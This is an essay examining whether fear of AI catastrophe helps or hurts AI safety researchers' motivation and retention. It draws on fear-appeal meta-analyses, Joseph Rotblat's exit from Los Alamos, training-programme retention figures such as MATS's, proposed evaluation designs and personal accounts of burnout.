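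The two essays conflict less than they seem to. The earlier one describes how a person should approach a question, wanting the answer whatever it is. The later one explains why a person would insist on a correct answer when a satisfying one is available. The mathematician who studies idealised agents has plenty of curiosity but may lack a reason to care whether her theorems apply to anything. *Twelve Virtues of Rationality* also ends by putting the goal of reaching the right answer above the other virtues, so even there curiosity doesn't quite come first.

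People can have something to protect without being afraid. A parent can look after a sick child calmly, and Bengio says that love for his children moved him rather than fear. So *Something to Protect* is a better argument for caring about the outcome than for dread. It's also advice rather than evidence. Yudkowsky already believed in 1999 that humanity's survival was at stake, and he still made his mistaken forecast about nanotechnology, though he hadn't written either essay by then.

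Fear conflicts with good judgment mainly when a researcher needs a particular answer. Suppose she has spent two years on a method for detecting deceptive models and believes that nothing else will be ready in time. She has a strong reason to find out whether it works, because people may die if they rely on it and it doesn't. But she may also find it unbearable to learn that it fails. A colleague who is merely curious would probably find the failure interesting. It might make sense for her to choose the problem and for him to run the final test, provided he is less invested in the method's success.

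## Whether urgency keeps people committed

Defenders of urgency say it keeps people working when their interest fades. Whether it does depends on what they mean by commitment. People use the word for at least three things: deciding to join the field, working hard for a period, and staying for years.

Suppose a man changes careers after an alarming talk, works 65 hours a week for 18 months, and quits. His colleague takes three years to decide to make the same change, then works 40 hours a week and is still in the field a decade later. At 46 working weeks a year, he works about 4,500 hours in total and she works 18,400, though only about 2,800 of hers come in her first 18 months. An employer who expects the important decisions about AI within two years might prefer him, while one who thinks good research judgment takes five years to develop would prefer her.

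Evidence about who joins doesn't show who will work hard, and evidence about joining or effort doesn't show who will stay. A student organiser who counts sign-ups after a talk learns only who joined. Grant's study of fundraising callers measured effort a month later, so it can't show who was still making calls after five years. The West Point study is more useful for understanding who stays, but it wasn't about fear.

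### Would calmer people work less?

The best argument for being careful about reducing fear comes from a commenter on a forum post about anxiety in AI safety. The post gave a rough estimate, from an AI model, that mental health problems reduce the field's output by 6–7%. The commenter replied that the anxiety and much of the effort have the same cause. People become convinced that the stakes are enormous and that too few others are working on the problem, which leads them to change careers and work hard but also makes them stressed.

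If that's right, the 6–7% leaves out the extra work that the same belief produces. The commenter still wanted to reduce stress and agreed with most of the post's remedies, but thought it would be tough to keep people motivated while doing so.

A common cause of fear and drive doesn't by itself mean that calmer people would work less, though. Rain makes pavements slippery and makes people carry umbrellas, but drying the pavement doesn't make people leave their umbrellas at home. A defender of urgency needs a further claim to conclude from the comment that removing the fear would remove the drive. Perhaps the belief moves people partly by frightening them, so that a researcher who knows the stakes are high works late only because she's scared. Or perhaps people can't lose the fear without also losing the belief, or at least no longer thinking about it.

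This last possibility seems fairly realistic. A researcher might stop reading about AI so that she can sleep. It works, but after three months the danger feels remote, and she takes a better-paid job at a bank. She hasn't changed her mind about any of the arguments, but she doesn't think about them much.

Rodriguez described a similar difficulty in the 80,000 Hours interview. Part of her guilt came from feeling that she might be one of the few people who could make a difference. She thought she would be happier seeing herself as one person playing a small part. But her organisation wanted people to be ambitious, and telling them to feel humble seemed to work against that. Greenberg said he would ask how the guilt helped her, how it harmed her, and whether she had really done anything wrong. He probably wouldn't try to reduce it by making her feel less special.

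Greenberg generally tries to reduce fear without changing what people believe about the risk. Therapists often ask anxious patients to weigh the evidence for and against a worry, but he thinks this doesn't help someone who has already studied the evidence and concluded that the danger is real. He advises changing habits instead. He subscribes to a service that sends him one news story a day, and he suggests that people in AI pick a few trusted sources and ignore the rest. Someone who does this would still know about the danger but be reminded of it less often.

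There is a little evidence that people can become calmer and keep working. The respondents to Greenberg's survey whose anxiety fell after they started working on the problem were still working on it, but people who lost their drive along with their fear had probably left before the survey. An organisation that runs peer-guided therapy groups for altruists says that its programme may add four to eight productive hours a week. If calm made people idle, we'd expect them to work less. However, the organisation has an interest in the result, and people whose fear helps them work are presumably less likely to join than people whose stress gets in their way.

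### Short bursts and two kinds of fuel

Greenberg's main objection to fear is that it doesn't work for long. In a summary of the episode, Rodriguez calls fear "an alarm designed to provoke short bursts of drastic action". If this is right, fear should help get people to join and work hard for a few weeks, but it should be bad at keeping them productive for years.

He compares researchers to Olympic athletes, who don't push their bodies to the limit every day, even if winning is all they care about, because rest and varied training make them faster. The comparison is a good argument that maximum effort every day doesn't produce the best results. But athletes know the date of the final, while nobody knows when the decisive period for AI will come. A researcher who always thinks it's about a year away may keep working at full effort for a decade.

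Greenberg also borrows a distinction from Stephen Zerfas, a guest on his podcast. People who run on "dirty fuel" get things done by being harsh with themselves, while those who run on "clean fuel" use motives that don't hurt them, such as excitement about a project or the pleasure of working with a friend. For example, a researcher who learns statistics because she's afraid of looking stupid will probably learn only enough to avoid that. If she also finds the subject interesting, she could choose a project that lets her enjoy it.

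Greenberg concedes that dirty fuel often works and says many high achievers use it, but he also says it does a lot of psychological harm and can lead to burnout in the long run. He suggests trying other motives on small tasks where failure wouldn't matter much, rather than giving up dirty fuel all at once, because people may have no other reliable way to make themselves work.

Dirty fuel may also look more effective than it is. People tend to be hardest on themselves after an unusually bad week, which is usually followed by a better one whatever they do, so they can easily credit the harshness for the improvement. And anyone who looks only at high achievers will miss the people who treated themselves just as badly and collapsed.

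The distinction is more about guilt than dread, and a person can feel either without the other. Someone who thinks AI is harmless can still berate himself over every late paper. So even if Greenberg is right about dirty fuel, a person who dreads a catastrophe but never feels guilty about resting might do fine.

Very little of the short-burst argument rests on data, and it relies partly on analogies to athletes and to two fuels. Greenberg's survey shows that strain is common, but it didn't follow people over time or compare different sources of motivation. One respondent described swinging between frantic work and "being deeply burnt out and procrastinating", which fits the argument well but is only one person's experience. The claim that such cycles become more common the longer people stay is the clinical opinion of a couple of therapists whom Rodriguez interviewed.

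Rodriguez said at the start of the episode that neither she nor Greenberg was an expert on the mental health of people who work on existential risks. Greenberg does know a lot about self-improvement, having gone through more than 100 self-help books and 20 kinds of therapy with a co-author and collected almost 500 techniques for a book. That research gives his advice on coping some weight, but it isn't evidence of how many months a frightened person can work well.

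If fear motivates people in bursts, frightened researchers' hours should vary more than those of calm researchers, even if the averages are the same. A frightened researcher might work 65 hours a week in March and 25 in April, while her calm colleague works 45 in both. Weekly records of hours and fear from a few hundred people over two years would show whether this happens, and whether the months of long hours become rarer.

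### What frightening messages can do

There is much better evidence on whether frightening people gets them to start acting. Psychologists have studied this for decades, mostly with health campaigns. A fear appeal is a message that describes a danger, such as lung cancer, and recommends a response, such as giving up smoking.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples covering 27,372 people. The experiments compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none, and measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The table gives effect sizes as *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. The last column converts *d* into the chance that a random person from the more frightened group would score higher than a random person from the other group, assuming scores follow a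 bell curve.

| Comparison | Samples | Effect (*d*) | Chance of scoring higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 248 | 0.29 | 58% |
| Message says people can act or that acting works | 92 | 0.43 | 62% |
| Message says neither | 154 | 0.21 | 56% |
| Recommends doing something once | 82 | 0.43 | 62% |
| Recommends doing something repeatedly | 166 | 0.21 | 56% |
| Very frightening against moderately frightening | 21 | −0.05 | 49% |

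Fear appeals work, but the effect is modest. It is about twice as large for one-time behaviours, such as getting vaccinated, as for repeated ones, such as exercising. Signing up for an AI safety course after an alarming talk is a single act, while a research career takes years of repeated work. This gives some support to the view that fear does more to bring people into the field than to keep them there. But nobody randomly assigned the behaviours, so the messages about one-time behaviours may have differed from the others in some other way.

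The experiments are also weak evidence about years of work, because most of them ended within hours. Of the 244 samples with a recorded delay, researchers tested 194 on the same day and only 27 after more than two weeks. The effect was no smaller in those 27, which slightly supports the case for urgency, but flossing more for a month after seeing a frightening leaflet is very different from working on AI safety for ten years.

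Another limitation is that these experiments tested messages rather than felt fear. Only 71 of the 248 samples included a measure of how afraid people felt. In those, the messages did frighten people quite a lot, but Tannenbaum and colleagues point out that some of the persuasion might have come from disgust or anger.

The results for behaviour are also less certain than the results for attitudes. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study checked whether people got vaccinated, and the fear appeal made no difference. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a decades-long dispute in which some psychologists argue that fear appeals work only in very rare cases. That view looks too pessimistic given the size of the meta-analysis,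 but a student who is enthusiastic after a talk may still not decide to change careers.

The effect of a message also depends on what it says about the recommended action. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) analysed 158 comparisons, many of them from the earlier meta-analysis, and covered only intentions and behaviour. The effect was 0.35 when a message said that the recommended action would work and 0.18 when it didn't mention this. Telling people that they were capable of the action made no clear difference (0.29 against 0.31).

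This is a problem for AI safety because nobody can honestly promise a student that interpretability research will prevent a catastrophe, the way a doctor can say that a tetanus vaccine prevents tetanus. An organiser can say that the work might help and explain how, but that is weaker reassurance than the messages in these experiments usually gave. Telling students they're smart enough to do the work is easier, but it may not add much.

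AI catastrophe also threatens everyone, while most fear appeals are about the listener's own body. In Bigsby and Albarracín's data, messages about the environment had an effect of 0.06, compared with 0.55 for cancer. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an effect of 0.24 for messages about the environment or society, perhaps because they counted attitudes too. The 0.06 and 0.24 figures each come from about a dozen samples. A person can protect herself from cervical cancer by getting screened, but cycling to work won't protect her from climate change, and AI is more like climate change in this respect.

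In a 1965 experiment that Tannenbaum and colleagues include, a message about a threat to the listener's family had a large effect on attitudes (0.84), and one about a threat to the nation had almost none (0.01). Each comparison had only 24 to 28 people, so the difference could easily be chance, but it would fit Bengio's account of being moved by the thought of his grandchild.

A student organiser will probably recruit about as many people with a moderately alarming talk followed by a specific suggestion as with a terrifying talk. The comparison between moderate and high fear is imprecise, since the data are compatible with anything from −0.34 to 0.24, but nothing suggests that the extra fear is worth the harm it might do to the audience.

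### Joseph Rotblat and the German bomb

The physicist Joseph Rotblat's career is one example of what happens to people's commitment when the threat that recruited them goes away, which the experiments don't show.

Rotblat was working in Warsaw when he realised in February 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible. He tried to push the idea out of his mind because he didn't think a scientist should work on weapons, as he recalled in an account published by the National Security Archive. But he worried that German scientists might not have the same scruples. That August, he asked his old professor for advice. The professor said he wouldn't do the work himself, but left the decision to Rotblat. When Germany overran Poland a few weeks later, Rotblat, by then in Liverpool, decided to go ahead. He hoped an Allied bomb would deter Hitler from using a German one.

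In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, Rotblat told the historian Martin Sherwin in 1989 that fear of the Germans was his only reason for working on the bomb. He reached Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, in January 1944, and the enormous scale of the project soon made him doubt that Germany could manage anything similar. He didn't leave immediately. *Joseph Rotblat*, a book about him, quotes his explanation that he couldn't be sure the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut, so he kept working, though he was very unhappy about it.

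Rotblat grew unhappier in March, when General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. The physicist Niels Bohr added to his unhappiness by talking to him about the danger of a nuclear arms race after the war. In October, according to the interview, Rotblat heard that intelligence showed the Germans weren't working on a bomb. He asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

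Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined mainly because of Germany, but they stayed. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 essay, he writes that the reason they gave most often was scientific curiosity. They wanted to find out whether their predictions would come true, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He adds that all these groups were scientists with a social conscience, and that most of the others were happy to let someone else decide how to use their work.

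Physicists who joined Los Alamos for the same reason had different reasons for staying. Curiosity was better than fear of Germany at keeping people there, as critics of fear would predict, but it kept them working on a weapon after the original reason for building it had gone. A funder who looked only at retention would have preferred the curious physicists to Rotblat, even if Rotblat had thought harder about what the work was for. Urgency also kept some people there, since the physicists who stayed because of Japan were responding to a different threat.

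There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on this story. Rotblat wrote the essay 40 years later and had an obvious interest in how it sounded. Security officers had forbidden him to discuss his reasons for leaving, so he pieced together his colleagues' motives from conversations before he gave notice and long afterwards. Sherwin was surprised that anyone at Los Alamos had known about the German programme as early as October, though Rotblat was certain of the date. The official reason for his departure was worry about his wife, whom he had left in Poland, and he told Sherwin that this was partly true. Brown's (2025) biography, *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls the circumstances "far more complicated than the moralistic account" in the essay, but no less noble.

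If the story is roughly right, people who are committed because of a threat stay committed for about as long as they believe in it. In AI safety, that could be an advantage, because if someone solved the problem, we'd want researchers to notice and do something else. But it's a disadvantage if people lose their sense of danger for bad reasons, such as a year without alarming news.

Rotblat also had a fairly definite piece of intelligence to rely on, which AI safety researchers may never get. They may be more likely to lose motivation for the opposite reason, because they decide that the danger is real and nothing can be done. The therapists Rodriguez spoke to said that some people become hopeless as they realise how hard the problem is. She deals with this by concentrating on the possible futures in which her work could make a difference. Greenberg says that anyone who is certain we're doomed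 is overconfident. Both are trying to preserve the belief that acting might work, which also seems to make fear appeals more effective.

Rotblat remained concerned about nuclear danger after he stopped fearing a German bomb. After Hiroshima, he resolved to campaign against nuclear weapons and to move into medical physics, where his work would help people directly. He became a leading figure in the Pugwash conferences, which first met in 1957 and brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Brown writes that he stayed active in them for the rest of his life, and he shared the Nobel Peace Prize with them in 1995. Someone can apparently stay concerned about a lasting threat for decades, though Rotblat also had a research career he found satisfying and colleagues who shared his concern. He never became confident that he would resist the original fear a second time, and wrote that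 he couldn't guarantee he wouldn't behave the same way in a similar situation.

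## What retention figures show

If urgency keeps people in AI safety for years, people who joined because they thought time was short should be more likely than others to still be there. Several training programmes publish retention figures, which give the share of entrants still working in the field after a stated time, and most are high. But none seems to split the figures by people's reasons for joining, so we can't use them to find out whether frightened people stay longer than curious ones.

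### Who counts as having stayed

MATS reports that, of the 18 fellows who answered a follow-up five months after their funded extensions, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some safety-related work. Retention was therefore 61% or 83%, depending on whether only full-time work counts. Only one of the 18 worked at a technical safety organisation.

Retention figures also depend on who counts as an entrant. The extension had 36 fellows, so half of them aren't in those figures. A course for beginners mostly admits people who have never worked in AI safety, so the share of them who work in it two years later mainly measures recruitment.

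People who study effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and overlaps with AI safety, have faced the same problem. Ben Todd's *More empirical data on ‘value drift’* counts people as dropouts only if they have both stopped engaging with the community and stopped working on paths it considers high-impact, so a researcher who stops going to meetups but keeps doing the research doesn't count. Todd also doesn't judge whether people left for good reasons, which seems wise, since someone who leaves AI safety after deciding that the danger is small may be right.

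### The main figures

Most of the published figures come from MATS, which surveyed its alumni in 2024 and has since put newer numbers in its advertisements, starting with MATS (2025). Of the other two figures in the table, one comes from a researcher who looked up alumni of nine fellowships and the other from the organisers of a 2022 online course on AI alignment.

| Group | People counted | Time since the programme | In the field | Who decided, and how |
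|---|---|---|---|---|
| First four MATS programmes (MATS) | 72 survey replies | About 6 months to 2 years | 78% | Alumni described their own work |
| MATS alumni from before 2025 (MATS) | Not stated | About a year or more | 80% | Not stated |
| MATS alumni from before 2026 (MATS) | Not stated | About 8 months or more | 75% | Not stated |
| Nine fellowships, including MATS | 647 online profiles | Varied | About 80% | One researcher, by eye and with AI tools |
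| 2022 alignment course | 342 people offered places | About 2 years | 36% | Organisers, from web searches and a survey |

The 78% in the first row combines the 49% who were employed or interning in AI safety with the 29% who were doing independent research. Only one person (1.4%) was working on making AI more capable. MATS originally put this figure at 7%, then removed two people who had finished the programme too late to count. It also left out two who answered after it had compiled the statistics, and including them would make the figure 3 out of 74, or 4.1%. Someone at MATS later wrote in a forum comment that, based on longer-term career data, alumni in safety jobs outnumbered those in capabilities jobs 8 to 1. The survey's ratio was 35 to 1, but it is unreliable because only one person was working on capabilities.

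The newer MATS figures are harder to assess because MATS doesn't explain them. An advertisement for its summer 2026 programme says about 80% of alumni work in the field, but the December 2025 announcement gives that figure only for those who graduated before 2025. The fall to 75% might mean that more people have left, that recent graduates can't find jobs, or that someone counted differently.

MATS also surveyed alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. Its breakdown by cohort covers 106 of these people and shows that about 95% worked at an AI safety organisation. But it also shows about 81% at a leading AI company, so most people must count as both, and the accompanying text gives a lower range for safety organisations. The coding may contain an error. The analysis treats the results as an upper bound anyway, because keen and successful alumni were more likely to reply.

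A third of the profiles behind the figure of about 80% for the nine fellowships belonged to MATS alumni, so the figure is only partly independent of MATS's numbers. The researcher had no formal definition of working in AI safety and described the result as a rough indication. The profiles covered only people who mentioned the fellowship on LinkedIn, probably a third to a half of all alumni. One commenter suspected that people who had left the field were less likely to mention the fellowship. If everyone who didn't mention it had left, the true figure would be between 27% and 40%.

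The course has the lowest figure and probably the best method, since its organisers tried to look up everyone they had accepted. They found 123 of 342 people (36%, though they give 37%) working roughly full-time on AI safety, up from 18 when they accepted them. Of the 105 extra people, 85 had already wanted to work in the field. The organisers think most of the other 20 wouldn't be there without the course. That would make it responsible for at most about 6% of participants joining the field, not counting those it helped to join sooner. An outside assessment of AI Safety Camp, another training programme, reached a similar estimate of 5–10%, according to Longterm Wiki.

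### The people who didn't reply

The 2024 MATS survey had a response rate of 46%. If the 72 people who replied were 46% of the alumni, there were about 72 / 0.46 = 157 alumni, and about 85 didn't reply. Of those who replied, 56 (78%) were working on AI safety. Retention among all alumni could therefore have been anywhere from 56 / 157, or 36%, if everyone who didn't reply had left the field, to (56 + 85) / 157, or 90%, if they had all stayed.

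Both extremes are unlikely. If people who didn't reply were half as likely to be in the field as people who did, retention would be about 57%. People who have left the field have little reason to fill in a survey about AI safety, but busy researchers ignore surveys too. MATS said at the time that it was separately looking up where every alumnus worked. If the later figures of 75–80% come from that search, the survey result was probably close to the true rate.

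Missing replies are a bigger problem when comparing motives. Suppose a programme has 40 frightened alumni and 40 curious ones, and 24 of each (60%) are still in the field. Half of those who stayed in each group answer a survey. Among those who left, 8 of the 16 curious people answer, but only 2 of the 16 frightened ones do, because the rest burned out and don't want to think about AI. The survey would put retention at 12 out of 14 (86%) for the frightened group and 12 out of 20 (60%) for the curious one. A defender of urgency could cite this as strong evidence that fear keeps people in the field, although both groups stayed at the same rate.

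In an effective altruism survey, 43% of respondents said their interest had grown over the past year and 18% said it had fallen. The people who ran the survey pointed out that those who had lost interest may have been less likely to take part.

### Staying without a steady job

A high retention figure can also hide a lot of movement between temporary posts. A researcher who takes a job at a non-profit and is still there three years later counts as retained. So does one who spends those three years doing a fellowship and an extension, being unemployed for four months, living on a grant for a year, and then starting a second fellowship.

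The second career is probably fairly common. About three-quarters of MATS fellows go on to a funded extension, and the 75% figure from August 2026 includes people who finished the main programme only the previous year, so some of them could still have been on extensions. Moving from one fellowship to another seems less common among MATS alumni. In the nine-fellowship dataset, only 6.9% of them had done another fellowship afterwards, compared with 20.2% of ERA alumni. A second fellowship isn't necessarily a bad sign. One commenter pointed out that some people need three months of funding and mentorship to change careers and others need six.

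Independent research is harder to classify. Some people choose it because they have a good idea that doesn't fit anyone's agenda, while others do it because nobody has hired them. One respondent to the MATS survey had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and wrote that "working with short term grants is too stressful for me now". This person might leave the field within a year because of job insecurity, which also explains some of the strain in the field.

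Urgency could make people more willing to put up with all this. A researcher who thinks AI may kill everyone within five years might accept a fourth short grant, while someone who only likes the problems would take a permanent job elsewhere. That would support the defenders' claim about commitment. But it could also leave the field with many exhausted people who won't let themselves quit, and they would count as successes in a retention figure.

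The figures also provide little evidence about long careers. MATS had about 157 alumni from its programmes up to summer 2023 and around 450 by the end of 2025, so about two-thirds of the people in its August 2026 figure had finished within the previous three years. If 10% of a programme's remaining alumni leave the field each year, 81% are still in it after two years, but only 35% after ten.

### An audit of 17 programmes

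Even an accurate retention figure wouldn't show that a programme had made people stay. In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited 17 training programmes, including MATS, BlueDot Impact and Anthropic's fellowship. None had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none had committed to a measure of success before a cohort started. Some figures appeared only in promotional material. One fellowship told potential applicants that 90% of its alumni had gone on to work in the field, but hadn't published a supporting report.

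In the 2024 MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have done the programme for no stipend. People that determined might well have entered AI safety without MATS. If so, retention is high partly because MATS selects people who are already committed, and this may matter more than any commitment the programme builds.

A MATS staff member objected that the programme mainly tries to get strong people into the field faster. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought forward a publication by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. The staff member also said that the funder Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail without publishing the results. Other commenters replied that a funder choosing between grants is not an independent evaluator, and that Coefficient Giving could publish its analyses. The auditor added that speed would be easy to measure by comparing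 how long accepted and rejected applicants take to find their first job.

Someone else proposed choosing among the best applicants by lottery for one round. The MATS staff member objected that human-level AI may be only a few years away, that each cohort matters, and that mentors are volunteers who want the strongest fellows. Results would also take 6 to 18 months. The staff member described the mood as a "wartime mentality" but asked for quick, cheap suggestions.

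This is an example of urgency affecting how people weigh evidence. A critic could say it leads them to skip the check that would show whether their work helps. But a lottery does have a downside if time is short, and it's reasonable to want a test with a smaller downside first. The auditor had one that wouldn't change who gets in.

### Comparing applicants on either side of the line

The auditor proposed a regression discontinuity design, which would compare applicants who scored just above a programme's admission cutoff with those who scored just below it. If the cutoff is 70, someone who scores 71 is probably no better a researcher than someone who scores 69, but only the first gets in. If 75% of the people just above the cutoff are working in the field 18 months later, compared with 60% of those just below, the programme probably caused most of the 15-point gap.

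The main assumption is that nothing else changes abruptly at the cutoff. This seems plausible where scores are noisy, and MATS describes fine distinctions within the top fifth of applicants as largely guesswork. The study wouldn't need a survey, because most people's jobs and publications could be found online. Programmes would need past applicants' consent, or some other legal basis, to use their scores this way.

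MATS would be an awkward place to compare applicants just above and just below a cutoff. In its summer 2026 round, applicants on the empirical track needed a minimum score to reach mentor review. But *MATS fellow selection* reports that mentors ranked almost nobody who scored just above that minimum, so clearing it hardly changed an applicant's chance of a place. MATS then made offers based on mentors' rankings rather than scores.

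A simpler study would compare the people who barely got an offer with the 63 on the waiting list. With 63 people in each group, a 15-point gap (75% against 60%) would have a margin of error of about 16 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Researchers would need around 150 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size, so they would have to pool several rounds or programmes.

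Many people on the waiting list would also reapply. MATS says it routinely accepts people who have applied many times. With three rounds a year, some of those on the list would become fellows before the 18 months were up, which would make the programme look less useful than it is.

Another commenter objected that programmes exist mainly for their best two or three participants, who are well above the admission cutoff. The auditor replied that these people are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points seem right. The comparison would help a funder decide whether to pay for ten more places, but it wouldn't show whether the programme is worth running.

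### What recording motive would add

This design would measure the effect of a programme but not the effect of fear. If the line is as arbitrary as the design assumes, about as many frightened people should fall just above it as just below it. That makes the comparison fair, but it also means any effect of motive cancels out.

Asking applicants about their entry motive would change this. Suppose that half of those near the line joined mainly out of dread and half out of curiosity, and that these are the shares working in the field 18 months later:

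| Entry motive | Just admitted | Just rejected | Effect of the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dread | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Curiosity | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Everyone | 75% | 55% | 20 points |

Researchers would have to ask about motive to learn that frightened people were less likely to stay but that the programme helped them much more. Otherwise, they would see only the bottom row. A fellowship that turned frightened people away because of their lower retention would be rejecting the people it helps most.

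The invented numbers make this look easier than it would be. If detecting a 15-point effect takes 150 people on each side of the line, detecting a 15-point difference between two effects takes about 600 on each side. Motives also wouldn't be randomly assigned. Frightened applicants might be younger, poorer or more prone to worry in general, and any of these could explain why they left.

Following everyone who applied would be easier. With 2,200 applicants, a study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.06 between dread and working in the field later, though the correlation wouldn't show that dread was the cause.

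MATS describes an internal memo in favor of stricter filtering for commitment to AI safety. That might raise retention, but it would also make fellows' motives more alike, so it would be even harder to tell from a study of fellows alone whether motive matters.

### Why people leave

There is less data on why people leave than on how many stay. *Retention in EA* (West, 2021) summarises conversations with about 20 people, mostly local group organisers, who knew a lot about why others drop out of effective altruism. Without prompting, 11 said that people leave because they can't find a way to contribute. Nine mentioned cultural fit, personal conflict or disagreement about which causes matter, seven mentioned life events such as moving or having a child, and five mentioned burnout or mental health.

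Fear isn't on the list, though it could have been counted as burnout. The most common answer suggests that many people leave because they don't find a useful role, which would affect both frightened and curious people. But West asked observers, and people may not tell a local organiser that they left because they couldn't stop thinking about extinction. The conversations also covered the whole movement, including people who worked on global poverty.

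The same people told West why others stay. Twelve mentioned friends and community, seven career benefits, six a wish to do good, and four learning important or interesting things. If AI safety is similar, both sides of the argument about fear and curiosity may be overlooking the main reason people stay, which is their friends and community.

There is less evidence from AI safety. Near the end of the MATS extension, 16 fellows described their main uncertainties. At least 60% worried about their technical readiness, what direction to take or how few jobs there were, and 30–50% raised funding and stability. Fewer mentioned their motivation for technical work or wondered whether the alignment problem can be solved. These fellows hadn't left the field, but their worries suggest that practical obstacles are more common than despair.

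Individual cases suggest different reasons for leaving. The person who wrote *I'm leaving AI alignment* after four years of trying to become a researcher named funding as the main requirement. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* describes a resident who arrived well connected and nearly certain about making a major life change to work in the field. The resident burned out quickly and went back towards a more conventional career. The cause seemed to be more than workload, because the resident already had trouble separating work from the rest of life, and living among AI safety people made that harder. This is close to what critics of fear as a motive predict, but the essay doesn't say whether the resident had been afraid.

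Concern about AI can also make people leave an employer without leaving the field. A former OpenAI researcher told Fortune (2024) that people who focused on safety were becoming marginalised. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reports that at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week of February 2026, several over ethical concerns. One was Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, whose resignation letter warned that "the world is in peril". A company's retention figures would count each of these people as a loss, including any who stayed in the field by doing safety work elsewhere.

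## What people say about their own reasons and careers

Some people have explained their motives in forum posts, interviews and resignation letters. These accounts show what can happen to someone and how it felt. One person who was terrified of AI at 21 and works on AI safety at 24 is enough to disprove the claim that fear always drives people away.

Even ten such people wouldn't show that this is common. People who joined calmly and had uneventful careers have little reason to write about it, and people in the middle of a crisis may not be able to. Those who do write can also be wrong about causes, because someone who became frightened, moved to Berkeley and started a demanding job in the same year can't know how that year would have gone without the fear.

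### Frightened newcomers

In November 2022, a Stanford student announced in *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* that they were dropping out to work on AI alignment. They had taken the subject seriously for about a year and recently spent an evening crying because they expected AI to destroy humanity's future.

Most of the post is about burnout, but the student doesn't blame fear for it. They had just read another post that seemed to tell weaker alignment researchers to do something else. They suspected people burn out partly because the community keeps hinting that they aren't good enough and can't become good enough. They thought someone with a year of research experience almost certainly has untried ways to improve.

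Fear could still be part of the cause. Hearing that you're a mediocre chess player is much worse if you think everyone will die when you lose. The student was also explaining burnout they had only heard about from others, and had no idea whether it was worse than elsewhere.

One person who replied had given up on AI safety for a relaxed, well-paid job in machine learning, and wished they had quit earlier. They thought blunter advice about who should stay might have spared them a lot of suffering. Another had studied maths and computer science for about two hours a day for almost seven months when a senior person at a 2015 workshop told them they probably weren't smart enough. Other senior people encouraged them, so they stayed, and two years later the person who had discouraged them admitted to being wrong. Neither said whether fear had brought them into the field.

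The researcher who is now 24 gives a clearer account of fear. At 21, they read one of Yudkowsky's bleakest essays and spent nearly a year "burned out", crying at night as they imagined AI taking away everyone they loved. They don't say whether they were already working in the field, so this may have been distress about AI rather than burnout from work. They still think the risk is real, but find their life rewarding and describe fear as a stage that people pass through.

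They credit their recovery to deciding that people's lives have meaning even if civilisation ends, and that human kindness might leave traces in the AI systems that replace us. But finding useful work may also have helped, as it did for some people in Greenberg's survey, or they may have felt better mainly because three years had passed.

One reader responded differently to Yudkowsky's 2022 post about dying with dignity, in which he was extremely pessimistic about humanity's chances. After also reading a research proposal they thought unworkable, they concluded that nobody knew what to do, which finally convinced them to try to solve alignment themselves. They set aside four days to think about how to formalise human values. They expected alignment work to remain a hobby because they lived in Europe and knew of no suitable organisations there.

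Another reader also decided that they couldn't leave the problem to the experts, but they were rather happy that they might live to see a utopia.

Neither reader fits the argument that frightened people defer more. They may have accepted Yudkowsky's view of the danger too readily, but they reacted by relying less on experts. The first reader was already reading technical proposals, so the post may only have sped up a decision they would have made anyway. It isn't clear whether either was still working on the problem a year later. Others in the discussion expected the post to demotivate many people, and those people would have had less reason to reply.

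### Fear as a distraction

The harshest criticism of fear comes from a man who was deeply involved in the rationalist community, a network of people interested in better reasoning, many of whom worry about AI. He describes 2015 and 2016 as the worst period, when everything felt epic and even how a workshop handled its rubbish seemed to affect whether humanity would survive. At other times he despaired. He says he more or less had to break down before he could stop.

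He doesn't say exactly why he first became involved. He explains what followed by saying that he and others were using thoughts about AI to distract themselves from an older pain, as an alcoholic uses drink. He argues that if your heart is racing but nothing you do in the next few minutes could help, you aren't seeing your situation accurately. He accepts that the danger from AI may be real, but thinks people in this state usually make it worse, so they should calm down before trying to help.

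Some readers recognised themselves, and one said the advice would have been very good for them when they were living that way, both for their own wellbeing and for whether their work did more good than harm. By contrast, another person said they would much rather build new things than prevent disasters, and were disappointed that the world had disasters to prevent. Another had worried that they weren't frightened enough, so they pictured the catastrophe to test whether they really believed in it, and felt a calm sadness instead of panic.

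The writer probably generalised too much from himself. One reply said that people can do good work while they gradually become less frightened, and that people have probably done most important work this way. That seems right, and it makes "get calm first" poor advice for someone who is anxious but coping.

Another reader gave a more social explanation for a similar experience. Much of their sense of belonging had depended on being someone who thought constantly about AI strategy, so they would have been scared to stop. They broke the habit partly by becoming more secure in other parts of their life. The man who wrote the post may also have needed other sources of security more than he needed to face an old pain, but it's hard to tell from his post.

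Another person suggested an experiment in which two groups would work on the same research problem, one feeling doomed and the other calm. Nobody seems to have tried it. It would test the question more directly than these stories do, though a few hours of induced doom would be a poor substitute for years of it.

### People who became frightened later

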